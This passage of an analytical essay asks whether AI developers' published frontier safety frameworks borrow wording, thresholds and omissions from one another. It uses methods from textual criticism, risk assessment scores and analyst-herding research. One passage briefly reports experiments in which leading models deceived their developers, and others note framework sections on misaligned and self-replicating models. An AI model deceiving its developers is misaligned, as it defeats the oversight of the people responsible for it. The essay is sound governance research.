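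Wilkerson and colleagues faced the same problem with bills. Members of Congress sometimes introduce matching bills at the same time, and a bill that later becomes law may have influenced others while it was still under discussion. They warned that in such cases the influence may run in the opposite direction from what the dates suggest. They were most confident when other evidence supported the match. For example, the health reform's rule on breaks for nursing mothers matches two identical bills from the House and the Senate, and the House sponsor states on her website that her provision went into the reform.

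Editors of old texts use the rule of thumb that the more difficult version of a phrase is more likely to be the original, because copyists tend to make difficult phrases easier. This rule favors Anthropic's "effective scaling" as the original, since it is harder to understand than "effective compute scaling". But Anthropic explains its phrase in the next sentence, so it could have shortened someone else's wording without confusing its readers. The rule is therefore only a slight reason to think that Anthropic's version came first.

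### Shared errors

The editors' main method works better than this rule because it relies on shared mistakes. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and introduced errors, which later scribes copied. If two manuscripts leave out the same line, they probably descend from a copy that already lacked it. A shared correct sentence is weaker evidence of a common source, since both manuscripts may have preserved what the author wrote. Editors group manuscripts by their shared errors and use the groups to draw a family tree.

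A shared error is evidence of copying only if two scribes would be unlikely to make it separately and a later scribe would be unlikely to correct it. Errors can also help show which manuscript was copied from the other. If manuscript B has all of A's errors and several of its own, B may be a copy of A, but A is unlikely to be a copy of B. The method works less well when a scribe has used two manuscripts, because the copy mixes errors from both. Microsoft's framework, which has phrases from three developers, would be a mixed copy of this kind.

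A misspelling can be evidence of copying only when it appears in more than one text. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for tracing text between states, matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost perfectly with a 2012 Louisiana bill. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as "16" for "sixteen", or were misspellings, such as "neurodeveolopmental". Because that misspelling appears in only one of the two bills, it isn't evidence that either came from the other. But if a third state's bill contained the same misspelling, its drafters probably worked from the text with the mistake.

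OpenAI's 2023 framework contains a small slip that could serve the same purpose. It gives a threat comparable to a "CDC Class A" biological agent as an example of a highly dangerous new threat, but the CDC, the American public health agency, calls its most dangerous group of potential bioterrorism agents Category A. "Class A" is unusual enough that finding it in another document would suggest copying, and a copier would have little reason to correct it because readers will understand it.

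OpenAI itself repeated the error. Its 2025 version, as quoted by METR, has "a novel CDC Class A biological agent", where the 2023 version lacked the "a". Someone evidently corrected the grammar but kept the wrong term, "Class A". We already know that OpenAI wrote the new version from the old one, so this is a small example of how such an error can survive editing.

No other developer seems to have repeated OpenAI's CDC example. METR's March 2025 comparison quotes passages on biological risk from nine frameworks, and only OpenAI's mentions a CDC class or category. Microsoft's framework includes the seven words that come just before the example in OpenAI's text, but not the example itself.

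This null result is weak evidence against copying. Suppose that a developer that borrowed from this passage would keep the example 30% of the time, and that an independent developer would almost never write "CDC Class A". The absence of the slip is then about $0.7/1 = 0.7$ times as likely if the developer borrowed as if it wrote independently, which would lower a 50% probability of borrowing to 41%. A match would have been close to proof of contact, but a developer that borrowed the passage could easily have dropped the example without leaving a trace.

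Two cyber thresholds in Google DeepMind's second framework, as quoted by METR, refer to "deletion of exfiltration" of information, presumably meaning "deletion or exfiltration". The repeated error suggests that someone pasted the words from one threshold into the other. None of the other passages on cyberattacks that METR quotes contains it. An assessor who wants to use this error as a marker of copying should first check Google DeepMind's own document, in case METR introduced it when transcribing the text.

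### Borrowed words and borrowed judgment

If Bexley used Arden's phrase, an official will want to know whether Bexley also adopted Arden's judgment about the risk. Bexley's scientists may have spent six months on their own assessment and then used Arden's phrase because it described their conclusion well. Lawyers often prefer wording that others have already published, and a shared phrase makes frameworks easier to compare.

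Suppose a developer that has read Arden's framework keeps a certain phrase 15% of the time if it did its own assessment and 30% of the time if it didn't. The phrase is then only twice as likely under herding. The same phrase may have a likelihood ratio of 200 in favor of contact, because a developer that hadn't seen Arden's wording would rarely write it. An assessor who used the 200 as the strength of the evidence for herding would greatly overstate that evidence.

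The phrase Microsoft shares with Anthropic is a good example of one company copying another's wording but not its judgment. Microsoft took words from Anthropic's list of things to investigate and used them in a High level, which affects Microsoft's decisions on safeguards and deployment. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Microsoft to copy. Microsoft's level also concerns a person of low to medium skill, whom Anthropic's passage doesn't mention.

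The clause about hardened targets also changed meaning between OpenAI's version and Microsoft's. Microsoft's covers a model that helps an expert, while OpenAI's requires the model to act alone, so a model could meet this part of Microsoft's threshold well before OpenAI's.

Anthropic also put a figure on its sentence about effective scaling, while Magic's sentence has none. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Its threshold is two years of that growth in a single year, which is $35^2 = 1{,}225$, or roughly a thousandfold. If Anthropic did take the phrase from Magic, it still had to work out for itself how fast scaling had to be to count as "dramatic".

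A developer can also adopt another's judgment while copying few of its words. Microsoft wrote its four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons mostly in its own language, but they follow OpenAI's 2023 levels step by step.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | No answer, or information that is already public |
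| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an existing expert develop a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training to create a threat | Helps an expert develop and deliver a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the whole process without people | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |

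Some of this order is common sense, because any team would worry more as weapons get worse and attackers need less skill. But a developer doesn't have to treat helping an expert with a novel weapon as equal to helping a beginner with a known one, and both companies do so at High and again at Critical. Google DeepMind, by contrast, put experts and amateurs in separate thresholds in 2024.

Magic also pairs the expert with the beginner in a single threshold. The Emirati company G42 comes close by putting help for a beginner beside the design of novel weapons, but it doesn't mention experts. The pairing may be obvious, or these companies may have learned it from OpenAI. An assessor can't tell which from later frameworks, because those may also have been influenced by OpenAI's. The assessor would need to find out whether biosecurity specialists paired the two before December 2023.

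Microsoft probably started from OpenAI's levels and revised them. It added delivery of the weapon to the requirements, and it has no counterpart to OpenAI's third route to Critical, in which a model connected to laboratory equipment does everything without human help. Changes like these take some thought, but they don't show that Microsoft tested whether the levels were in the right place. If an official is counting independent opinions on novices, Microsoft's biological levels should count as much less than one, even though a search for copied sentences would find only seven words.

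A developer may reword what it borrows, sometimes to hide the borrowing but more often because its editors rewrite everything in the house style. G42's biological threshold refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience". OpenAI's 2023 framework gives an "introductory undergraduate biology course" as an example of basic training. The two phrases describe much the same person, but a search for five-word matches would miss them, and the resemblance alone is too slight to prove anything.

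A lack of matching phrases is poor evidence of independence. Suppose that half of the developers that borrow a threshold reword it enough to remove every rare phrase, and that 98% of independent developers share no rare phrase with an earlier framework. Finding no shared rare phrase is then $0.98/0.5$, or about 2, times as likely if a developer worked independently as if it borrowed. The ratio is lower for a developer whose lawyers rewrite everything it publishes, and an assessor should then compare what the thresholds require instead of their wording.

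## Shared omissions

A developer that rewords everything it borrows may still leave out whatever its source left out. Suppose neither Arden's framework nor Bexley's covers what the company would do if someone stole a dangerous model. Bexley's drafters may have worked from Arden's text and never thought about theft. But an assessor can infer this only if a competent team working alone would probably have covered theft, since otherwise both teams could easily have left it out independently.

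The assessor therefore needs a list of what a good framework should contain, written by people who haven't looked at the frameworks. People who read the frameworks first will notice what is missing and can easily convince themselves that it obviously belonged there.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) comes close to providing such a list. It reports a survey of experts from leading AI developers, universities and civil society about what those developers should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, and 98% of these agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit it. The survey was published in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first framework, so the frameworks can't have influenced the answers. But it is easier to agree with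 a statement than to think of it unprompted, so the survey probably overstates how often an independent author would include each item.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a longer and more demanding list. They assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process.

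Researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. The other possible scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

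The median developer scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the best score any developer got on each criterion, using the usual weights. A developer that adopted the best existing passage for every criterion would score three times the median.

If all twelve developers had copied one framework, the ceiling would be close to that framework's score. Instead, it is 20 points above Anthropic's, because different developers cover different things. For example, only G42 describes a proper risk committee of senior managers, and only OpenAI and NAVER describe a strong board-level one. The omissions that all twelve share are in the 46 points above the ceiling.

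### What nearly every developer leaves out

On nine of the 65 criteria, no developer scores above 10%.

| Missing item | Best score | Developers above 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity | 0% | None |
| Reasons for tolerating more risk than other industries do | 0% | None |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | None |
| A probability attached to the harm the developer would tolerate | 10% | OpenAI, Meta, Magic |
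| Advice from the public or regulators on tolerable risk | 10% | Google DeepMind |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| An internal search for unknown risks before release | 10% | G42, Amazon, NVIDIA |
| An outside search for unknown risks before release | 10% | Amazon |
| A way to update risk models after tests find something new | 10% | NVIDIA |

Four of the nine concern tolerable risk, the most risk a developer would accept. A full statement might be "less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage", which is close to an example from Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept.

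The thresholds themselves contain almost as few numbers. No developer scores above 25% for defining its capability thresholds quantitatively, and eight score 10% or less. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found the same weakness in the thresholds for cyberattacks. Most developers treat a threshold as a yes-or-no line, with no probabilities. A few developers do include numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws, and Meta's refers to flaws that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find.

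If a developer hasn't said how much risk is too much, nobody outside the company, including officials, can check whether its threshold is set at the right level.

### How far to trust the scores

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, warned that many qualities of a framework are hard to measure objectively, so graders may give inconsistent scores. They suggested surveying outside researchers, running Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again), or hiring auditors with access to confidential information. Stelling and colleagues relied on one small team and tried to reduce the problem by publishing their reasons, so anyone can dispute a score. They also disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

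Consistent scoring can itself create the appearance of a shared omission. If one team reads a criterion very strictly, it will give all twelve developers a low score.

METR's counts of common elements are a good check on whether an omission is industry-wide. METR found safeguards for released models, accountability measures and a plan for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks. Eleven include protections against theft of the model itself, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. None of these elements is missing across the industry. Nor is a cyber threshold, which Anthropic lacked but several other developers had.

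The two assessments agree exactly on one subject, whether developers intend to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. METR found that seven do, and the other five all score 0% on the matching criterion in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. The two assessments differ on whether frameworks address how often to test. METR counts nine that do, but Stelling and colleagues give four of those nine (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) 10% or less, because they wanted both a regular interval and a rule tied to computing power. Whether testing frequency is a shared omission therefore depends on how much an assessor asks for.

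METR's list has the opposite weakness, because METR drew its elements from the frameworks and so could not have found anything that all of them lack. Stelling and colleagues' criteria come mostly from outside the frameworks, though Campos and colleagues also used emerging practice in the AI industry.

A bigger problem for judging independence is that the criteria are, in Stelling and colleagues' words, "an aspirational benchmark". High standards suit their aim of measuring how far developers fall short of industries with decades of practice, but a competent author in a young field might well miss those standards without copying anyone. So an assessor who uses the criteria to find missing items still has to estimate how often independent authors would leave them out.

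### How often independent authors would leave something out

Suppose that each author working alone omits an item with probability $q$. The chance that all twelve omit it is $q^{12}$. For omission rates of 80% and 50%, this gives

$$0.8^{12} \approx 0.069 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5^{12} \approx 0.00024,$$

or about 7% and 0.02%. Now suppose instead that eleven developers copied everything from the first. All twelve then omit the item whenever the first one does, which has probability $q$. The likelihood ratio in favor of copying is

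$$\frac{q}{q^{12}} = \frac{1}{q^{11}}.$$

When twelve documents all omit the same item, the likelihood ratio favoring copying from one source over independent writing is about 2,000 if independent authors omit the item half the time, 12 if they omit it 80% of the time, and 1.8 if they omit it 95% of the time. The shared omission can therefore be very strong evidence of copying or almost none, depending on how often independent authors leave the item out.

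The number of criteria also matters. If twelve independently written frameworks each had an 85% chance of omitting any given criterion, we would expect about nine of the 65 criteria ($65 \times 0.85^{12}$) to be missing from all twelve by chance, which is as many as the assessment found.

Only a little over 60% of the 780 scores are 10% or less. If developers were equally likely to miss every criterion, that rate would produce about 0.2 criteria that all of them missed, rather than nine. The omissions are concentrated on particular criteria much more than chance would explain. Copying would have this effect, but so would an obstacle that makes some criteria hard for everyone.

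An assessor who is unsure about such an obstacle shouldn't simply use an average omission rate. Say there is an even chance that an obstacle exists and makes 95% of independent authors omit an item, and that otherwise only 50% omit it. The chance that all twelve do is

$$0.5 \times 0.95^{12} + 0.5 \times 0.5^{12} \approx 0.27.$$

The average omission rate is 72.5%, and $0.725^{12}$ is about 0.02. Using the average would make the shared omission look 34 times as likely under copying as under independent work, but the correct ratio is 2.7.

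Documents from other dangerous industries could supply a base rate for a given omission. An assessor could collect airlines' safety policies, nuclear operators' safety reports and banks' statements of how much risk they will accept, then count how many leave out the same item. Early documents make the fairest comparison, because these industries have had decades to fill their gaps. Documents that follow a legal template are unsuitable, because they reflect the law more than their authors' judgment. The assessor also has to account for who sets the limit on risk. If an aviation regulator has already said how much risk is tolerable, an airline has little reason to repeat it, whereas AI developers have no such official figure.

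The sample needs to be large. If 14 of 20 such documents omitted the item, the estimated rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 48% to 85%. The chance of twelve joint omissions would then range from 0.015% to 14%, nearly a thousandfold difference. Even with 200 documents and the same 70% rate, the highest plausible chance would be about nine times the lowest.

### Innocent reasons for a common gap

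The most obvious obstacle is that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a given model will lead to a catastrophic attack. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the peer ceiling is only 39% for risk analysis, which includes thresholds and tolerable risk, but 75% for governance. Developers could copy banks' use of risk committees and auditors, but may not have had a method of risk analysis to adopt. Jackson and colleagues think that Bayesian networks, which combine test results and expert estimates into probabilities, could help. They worked through a phishing example, but admit that researchers have hardly used the method for AI risk.

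This excuse is weaker than it first appears for tolerable risk, because a developer can say what chance of a thousand deaths it would accept without knowing how to measure that chance for any particular model.

Legal advice explains that gap better. Few company lawyers would let their client publish a sentence accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a thousand people, and twelve legal departments could each object without being in contact. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose developers to liability. California can now fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but legislators introduced the bill allowing those fines only in January 2025, so it can't explain gaps in the frameworks of 2023 and 2024.

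Some promises also carry a competitive risk. A developer that lets outside evaluators publish whatever they find may give its competitors a damaging report, and no competitor has to take the same risk. Each developer has this reason to leave out such a promise whether or not it has read the other frameworks.

Secrecy is a good reason to leave out details such as the steps of a biological attack or the exact weaknesses of a safeguard, but not the name of the executive responsible for risk. Before accepting secrecy as an explanation, an assessor should ask what harm publishing each omitted item would do.

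Frameworks that draw on a common source can also omit the same things. According to METR's *Published company policies*, METR has written two example frameworks and offers to help developers with theirs. METR says the examples are only illustrations, but a busy drafter could treat one as a checklist. To test this explanation, a reader can check whether the examples lack the same items and whether METR published them before the frameworks came out.

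### Separating these reasons from copying

Developers in different circumstances have different reasons to leave things out, so an assessor can check whether a gap is more common in some circumstances than in others. The twelve developers include a start-up (Magic), a Korean internet company (NAVER), an Emirati company (G42) and some of the largest companies in the world. If cost were the reason for a gap, it should appear mainly among the smaller firms.

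Seven of the twelve developers score 0% for involving internal auditors, including Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and Magic. Cost might explain this for Magic but probably not for Amazon, though Amazon may have thought its general audit rules already applied. Microsoft, which scores 50%, wrote that its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit. An omission shared by very different developers is evidence against reasons that apply only to some of them, such as cost, but not against reasons that apply to all of them, such as a missing method.

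When frameworks all lack the same method, an assessor can check whether any framework has ever included it. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, though its 2025 version did not, as Stelling and colleagues point out. So at least one developer thought this worth including when hardly any frameworks existed. Any developer that used OpenAI's 2023 text as its model would have seen the promise. The absence of a similar promise in other frameworks is therefore weak evidence that they copied from OpenAI, unless they copied only the thresholds.

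Microsoft's biological levels closely follow OpenAI's, but the two frameworks have different gaps. Microsoft scores 75% on testing frequency, where OpenAI scores 0%, and 0% on having a committee that advises management about risk, where OpenAI scores 90%. These differences are some evidence that Microsoft wrote the rest of its framework separately, even if it borrowed the levels.

How a gap closes can also help explain why developers shared it. If a new measurement method lets them fill it, several should do so soon after the method appears, and their versions should differ. If one developer fills it without a new method and the others then add much the same passage, they could probably have filled it earlier. That would weaken the technical explanation for the gap, but it wouldn't prove that they had copied the original omission. They may all have thought of the item but been reluctant to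 go first.

Some gaps began to close in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, on misaligned models and on models that can copy themselves and spread. In December 2025, however, METR listed manipulation as a covered risk in only two of the twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's. An assessor would have to check whether the additions followed new research, another developer's framework or the EU's code of practice, which came out in July 2025.

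No developer in the assessment had closed the gap on tolerable risk, so this test can't yet be applied to that gap. I think legal caution is the most likely reason for it, because legal caution would affect all twelve developers and could explain the gap even if no method were missing. If so, independent authors would omit the item nearly every time, and the shared gap would be little evidence of copying. It would also be no evidence that the developers considered a stated limit unnecessary for safety, so an official shouldn't count their silence as twelve expert opinions against requiring one.

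## Revisions after one developer moves

The order in which developers revise their frameworks can help show who follows whom. Suppose Arden extends its threshold from novices to trained biologists in March, and Bexley makes the same change in April. If nothing else that spring would have prompted the change, Bexley probably followed Arden. But if a large study of trained biologists came out in February, both companies may have been responding to it.

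An assessor can look for followers in four steps:

1. List every revision of every framework, with its date and each feature it changed.
2. List the outside events that could have moved everyone, such as laws, deadlines, studies and accidents.
3. For each change, check whether other developers changed the same feature in the same direction, sooner than the outside events explain.
4. Record the developers that revised their frameworks in the same period and left that feature alone.

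How soon is suspicious depends on how often developers would change the feature anyway. Suppose that a developer working alone changes a given feature once in five years on average. The chance that it does so within $t$ years of another developer's move is

$$1 - e^{-t/5},$$

which is about 5% for three months and 35% for 26 months. If a follower makes the change within three months half the time, a match that quick is about 10 times as likely under following as under independent work. If 80% of followers make it within 26 months, a match within that longer period is only 2.3 times as likely. A common deadline can make even a quick match worthless. If 70% of developers working alone would make the change in the month before a deadline, and 80% of followers would, the ratio is 1.1.

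### The revisions since 2024

The table shows the main revisions. Anthropic keeps a dated list of its own revisions, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, gives the dates of the framework's four versions.

| Date | Developer and version | Main changes | Stated reason or nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First framework | Four days before the Seoul commitments |
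| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for AI research; longer testing interval | A year's experience with the first policy |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | A security level for each threshold; an approach to deceptive models | Work with outside experts; the Seoul deadline |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others | First frameworks | The Seoul deadline |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold for state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To show which abilities need more than its ASL-3 safeguards |
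| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Fewer risk levels; a clause about competitors | More detail on designing and checking safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrower security standard | The threats in question did not call for more |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Two months after the EU's code of practice |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with commitments about competitors and a new split between weapons | A collective action problem |
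| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | A lower tier of thresholds; stronger security | No press release |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Two revisions of the AI research threshold and one of the novel-weapons threshold | Readers' questions; a closer fit to the threat |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | New text not yet published | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities |

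Anthropic has published nine versions, compared with four from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI, so it made eight of the three companies' twelve revisions. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, it never went more than 43 days without a new version, so any change another developer made in those months came shortly after one of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 came out 15 days after Anthropic's version 3.1, but Anthropic's mostly clarified its wording, so the short gap isn't evidence that Google DeepMind was following Anthropic. An assessor has to compare features, because comparing dates alone would make every other developer appear to follow Anthropic.

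### Deadlines set by governments

Companies had promised in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish before the Paris summit, and the cluster in February 2025 followed from that promise. Google DeepMind published its second version on February 4, days before the summit began.

Companies also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. This promise is probably a major reason why most frameworks, as METR found, include conditions for halting deployment. But it let companies define their thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or other factors.

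The companies also promised to give public reasons if they changed their approach. This makes the stated reasons easier to find but less informative, because a company that had copied a rival would have to give a reason too.

Laws produced a second cluster. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents to meet legal requirements, while Google DeepMind kept everything in one framework. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers harmful manipulation, as Google DeepMind's framework has since September 2025. The EU's code explains this match better than Google DeepMind's example does. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address, and OpenAI covers it only in the document it wrote for regulators. Fortune (2025) reported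 that the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's other framework, which sets out the company's own approach, no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately keep the documents separate. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, while Anthropic uses the term's plain meaning in its policy and addresses the statutory definition elsewhere. Google DeepMind's own judgments are harder to separate from what the law requires. Version 3.1 of its framework has a section on "risk acceptance determination", a phrase from the EU's code, so some of the framework's wording probably comes from lawyers.

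### How researchers allow for common news

Financial analysts pose the same problem as AI developers, since they publish judgments one after another and read the same news. In *Herding among Security Analysts* (2000), the economist Ivo Welch measured how earlier recommendations to buy or sell a share affected later ones. Each revision influenced the next two analysts, and the prevailing consensus had a separate influence.

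Welch used later share price movements to test whether analysts were responding to news or just following each other. If they were responding to the same news, they should follow earlier recommendations more closely when those recommendations turn out to be right. He found this pattern for the most recent revisions, which suggests that they carried fresh information. But analysts moved towards the consensus as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were probably following it without much information.

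Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati came to a different conclusion about forecasts of company earnings in *Who Herds?* (2006). Their test starts from an analyst who privately expects earnings of $1.20 a share when the consensus is $1.00. An analyst who herds might publish $1.10, and actual earnings would then exceed the forecast more than half the time. Writing $F$ for the forecast, $C$ for the consensus and $E$ for the earnings, they calculated

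$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(F > E \mid F > C) + P(F < E \mid F < C)\right].$$

Honest forecasts give an average of one half, and herding gives less. A common surprise hardly affects this average. If a recession makes every forecast too high, for example, the first probability rises and the second falls by about as much.

The value they found was above one half, meaning that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, perhaps because an unusual forecast attracts attention. It is therefore not safe to assume herding by default, even among people who watch each other closely. A developer might likewise make its framework deliberately distinctive.

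Neither test works on safety frameworks, because both need an outcome to compare with the judgment. A company reports its earnings every quarter, but nobody ever announces what the right biological threshold was. An assessor can still borrow the idea of first looking for news that both companies had seen. Google DeepMind added its approach to deceptive models in February 2025. OpenAI revised its framework ten weeks later and, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, gave much more space to misaligned models inside the company. Despite the short gap, the match is weak evidence that OpenAI followed Google DeepMind, because both companies would have read two sets of experiments published in December 2024. In these experiments, one by Apollo Research and the other by a team from Anthropic and Redwood Research, leading models deceived their developers.

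### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now all make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind argued in February 2025 that one company's security measures do much less good if the others don't adopt them. OpenAI added a clause about competitors that April, and Anthropic rewrote its policy around a similar idea in February 2026. Judging by the dates, the idea seems to have spread from one company to the next.

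The clauses themselves differ a good deal:

- Google DeepMind may treat a release as adding little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It can also accept a level of security that matches what others apply to similar models. These terms are in version 3.1.
- OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".
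- Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable whatever others do. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.

Their stated reasons are similar. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security "a collective-action problem", and Anthropic used almost the same words a year later. Anthropic explains more fully that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. OpenAI's clause relies on a similar comparison, between the risk its model adds and existing risk.

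A simple calculation shows why any developer might think of this alone. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker tries each in turn. Each company's safeguards stop the attacker 90% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27.$$

If one company removes its safeguards altogether, the attacker always succeeds, and the other two get no benefit from theirs. Every company faces this problem whether or not it has read the others' frameworks.

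The same calculation shows the danger in such clauses. If the first company only weakens its safeguards, so that they stop the attacker half the time, the attacker's chance rises from 27% to about 60%. If a second company does the same, the chance rises to 78%, and a third raises it to 88%. Each step adds less risk than the one before, so each company can more easily say that its own step hardly matters. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process if the company kept to them, particularly its promise to stay more protective than the developer it was reacting to.

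The timing is also weaker evidence of herding than it looks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, which gave American developers a common reason to think about rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic may even have addressed this before OpenAI did. Version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect two weeks before OpenAI's revision, appears to have a footnote allowing for lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. An assessor should confirm the footnote and find the first version that contains it. If the footnote is there, Anthropic's 2026 text expanded the company's own earlier idea, and OpenAI may have been the follower.

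I think the incentive explains these clauses better than copying does. The three companies face the same problem and share some economic vocabulary, but their rules and conditions differ.

Critics have focused on what the clauses permit. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now commits to safety only while it leads. His objection leaves out Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors, but he is right that Anthropic gave up a stronger promise and that it can change the current one too.

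If OpenAI used its clause to weaken its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones, the resulting similarity would be by design, and an official should not treat it as independent evidence that weaker safeguards are enough. The change would at least be easy to identify, since OpenAI has promised to announce it. The clauses apply to safeguards, however, and do not change the capability thresholds.

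### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also divided chemical and biological weapons into non-novel and novel ones, a split that looks much like OpenAI's. OpenAI had distinguished known from novel threats since December 2023. In its 2025 version, the High level concerns novices and known threats, while one route to Critical concerns experts and novel threats.

Anthropic changed only the upper tier. Zvi points out that the non-novel threshold is the old CBRN-3, the tier about people with basic technical training, under another name. In March 2025 Anthropic had defined the upper tier by the attacker, a state weapons programme with moderate resources, but in 2026 it defined the tier by the weapon.

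The details of the upper tier don't come from OpenAI. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes a model that can replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. The experts are a few hundred leading specialists, the team has millions of dollars, and the weapon it would develop could have effects as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares the model with the best AI models of 2023. For its Critical level, OpenAI describes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but it doesn't mention a team, budget or pandemic.

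If Anthropic was following OpenAI, it was also slow to do so. It made the change 26 months after OpenAI's first framework and ten months after the second, and it kept its old tiers in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, which it issued in the meantime. With the rates assumed above, a match after 26 months is at most 2.3 times as likely if Anthropic was following OpenAI as if it acted independently. Even that ratio is too high if biosecurity specialists commonly separate known agents from new ones, because Anthropic could then have learned the distinction from its advisers.

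Anthropic's later behaviour looks more independent. It revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026 to better fit the threat it had in mind, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. No other developer is known to have changed this feature that spring in a way that would have prompted the revision. If Anthropic took the basic distinction from OpenAI, it has since developed it enough for the upper tier to count as largely its own judgment.

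When Google DeepMind added a second level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in April 2026, it could have adopted the distinction and had two ready-made second tiers to choose from. It used neither and divided the subject by severity instead. The new level covers "significant" harm and the existing one "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for never explaining the difference.

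### The revisions of 2026

When Anthropic published version 3.0, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* predicted that the new version would affect other companies. GovAI hoped they would adopt Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which are regular public accounts of the danger from all its models, and feared they would use the changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The first test of whether other developers would follow Anthropic came 52 days later, when Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Anthropic's Risk Reports, and it keeps a cyber threshold, which Anthropic no longer has. It raises the security standard for misuse by adding background checks, insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. It also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which require a proportionate response to a model before it reaches the level of severe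 harm. OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier, when it removed its lower levels.

Google DeepMind knew what the other companies had written, because version 3.1 cites both of their frameworks in its first footnote. Its choices are evidence against herding on these features, but they don't show that it exaggerated its differences as the earnings analysts did, since it may just have disagreed with the other companies.

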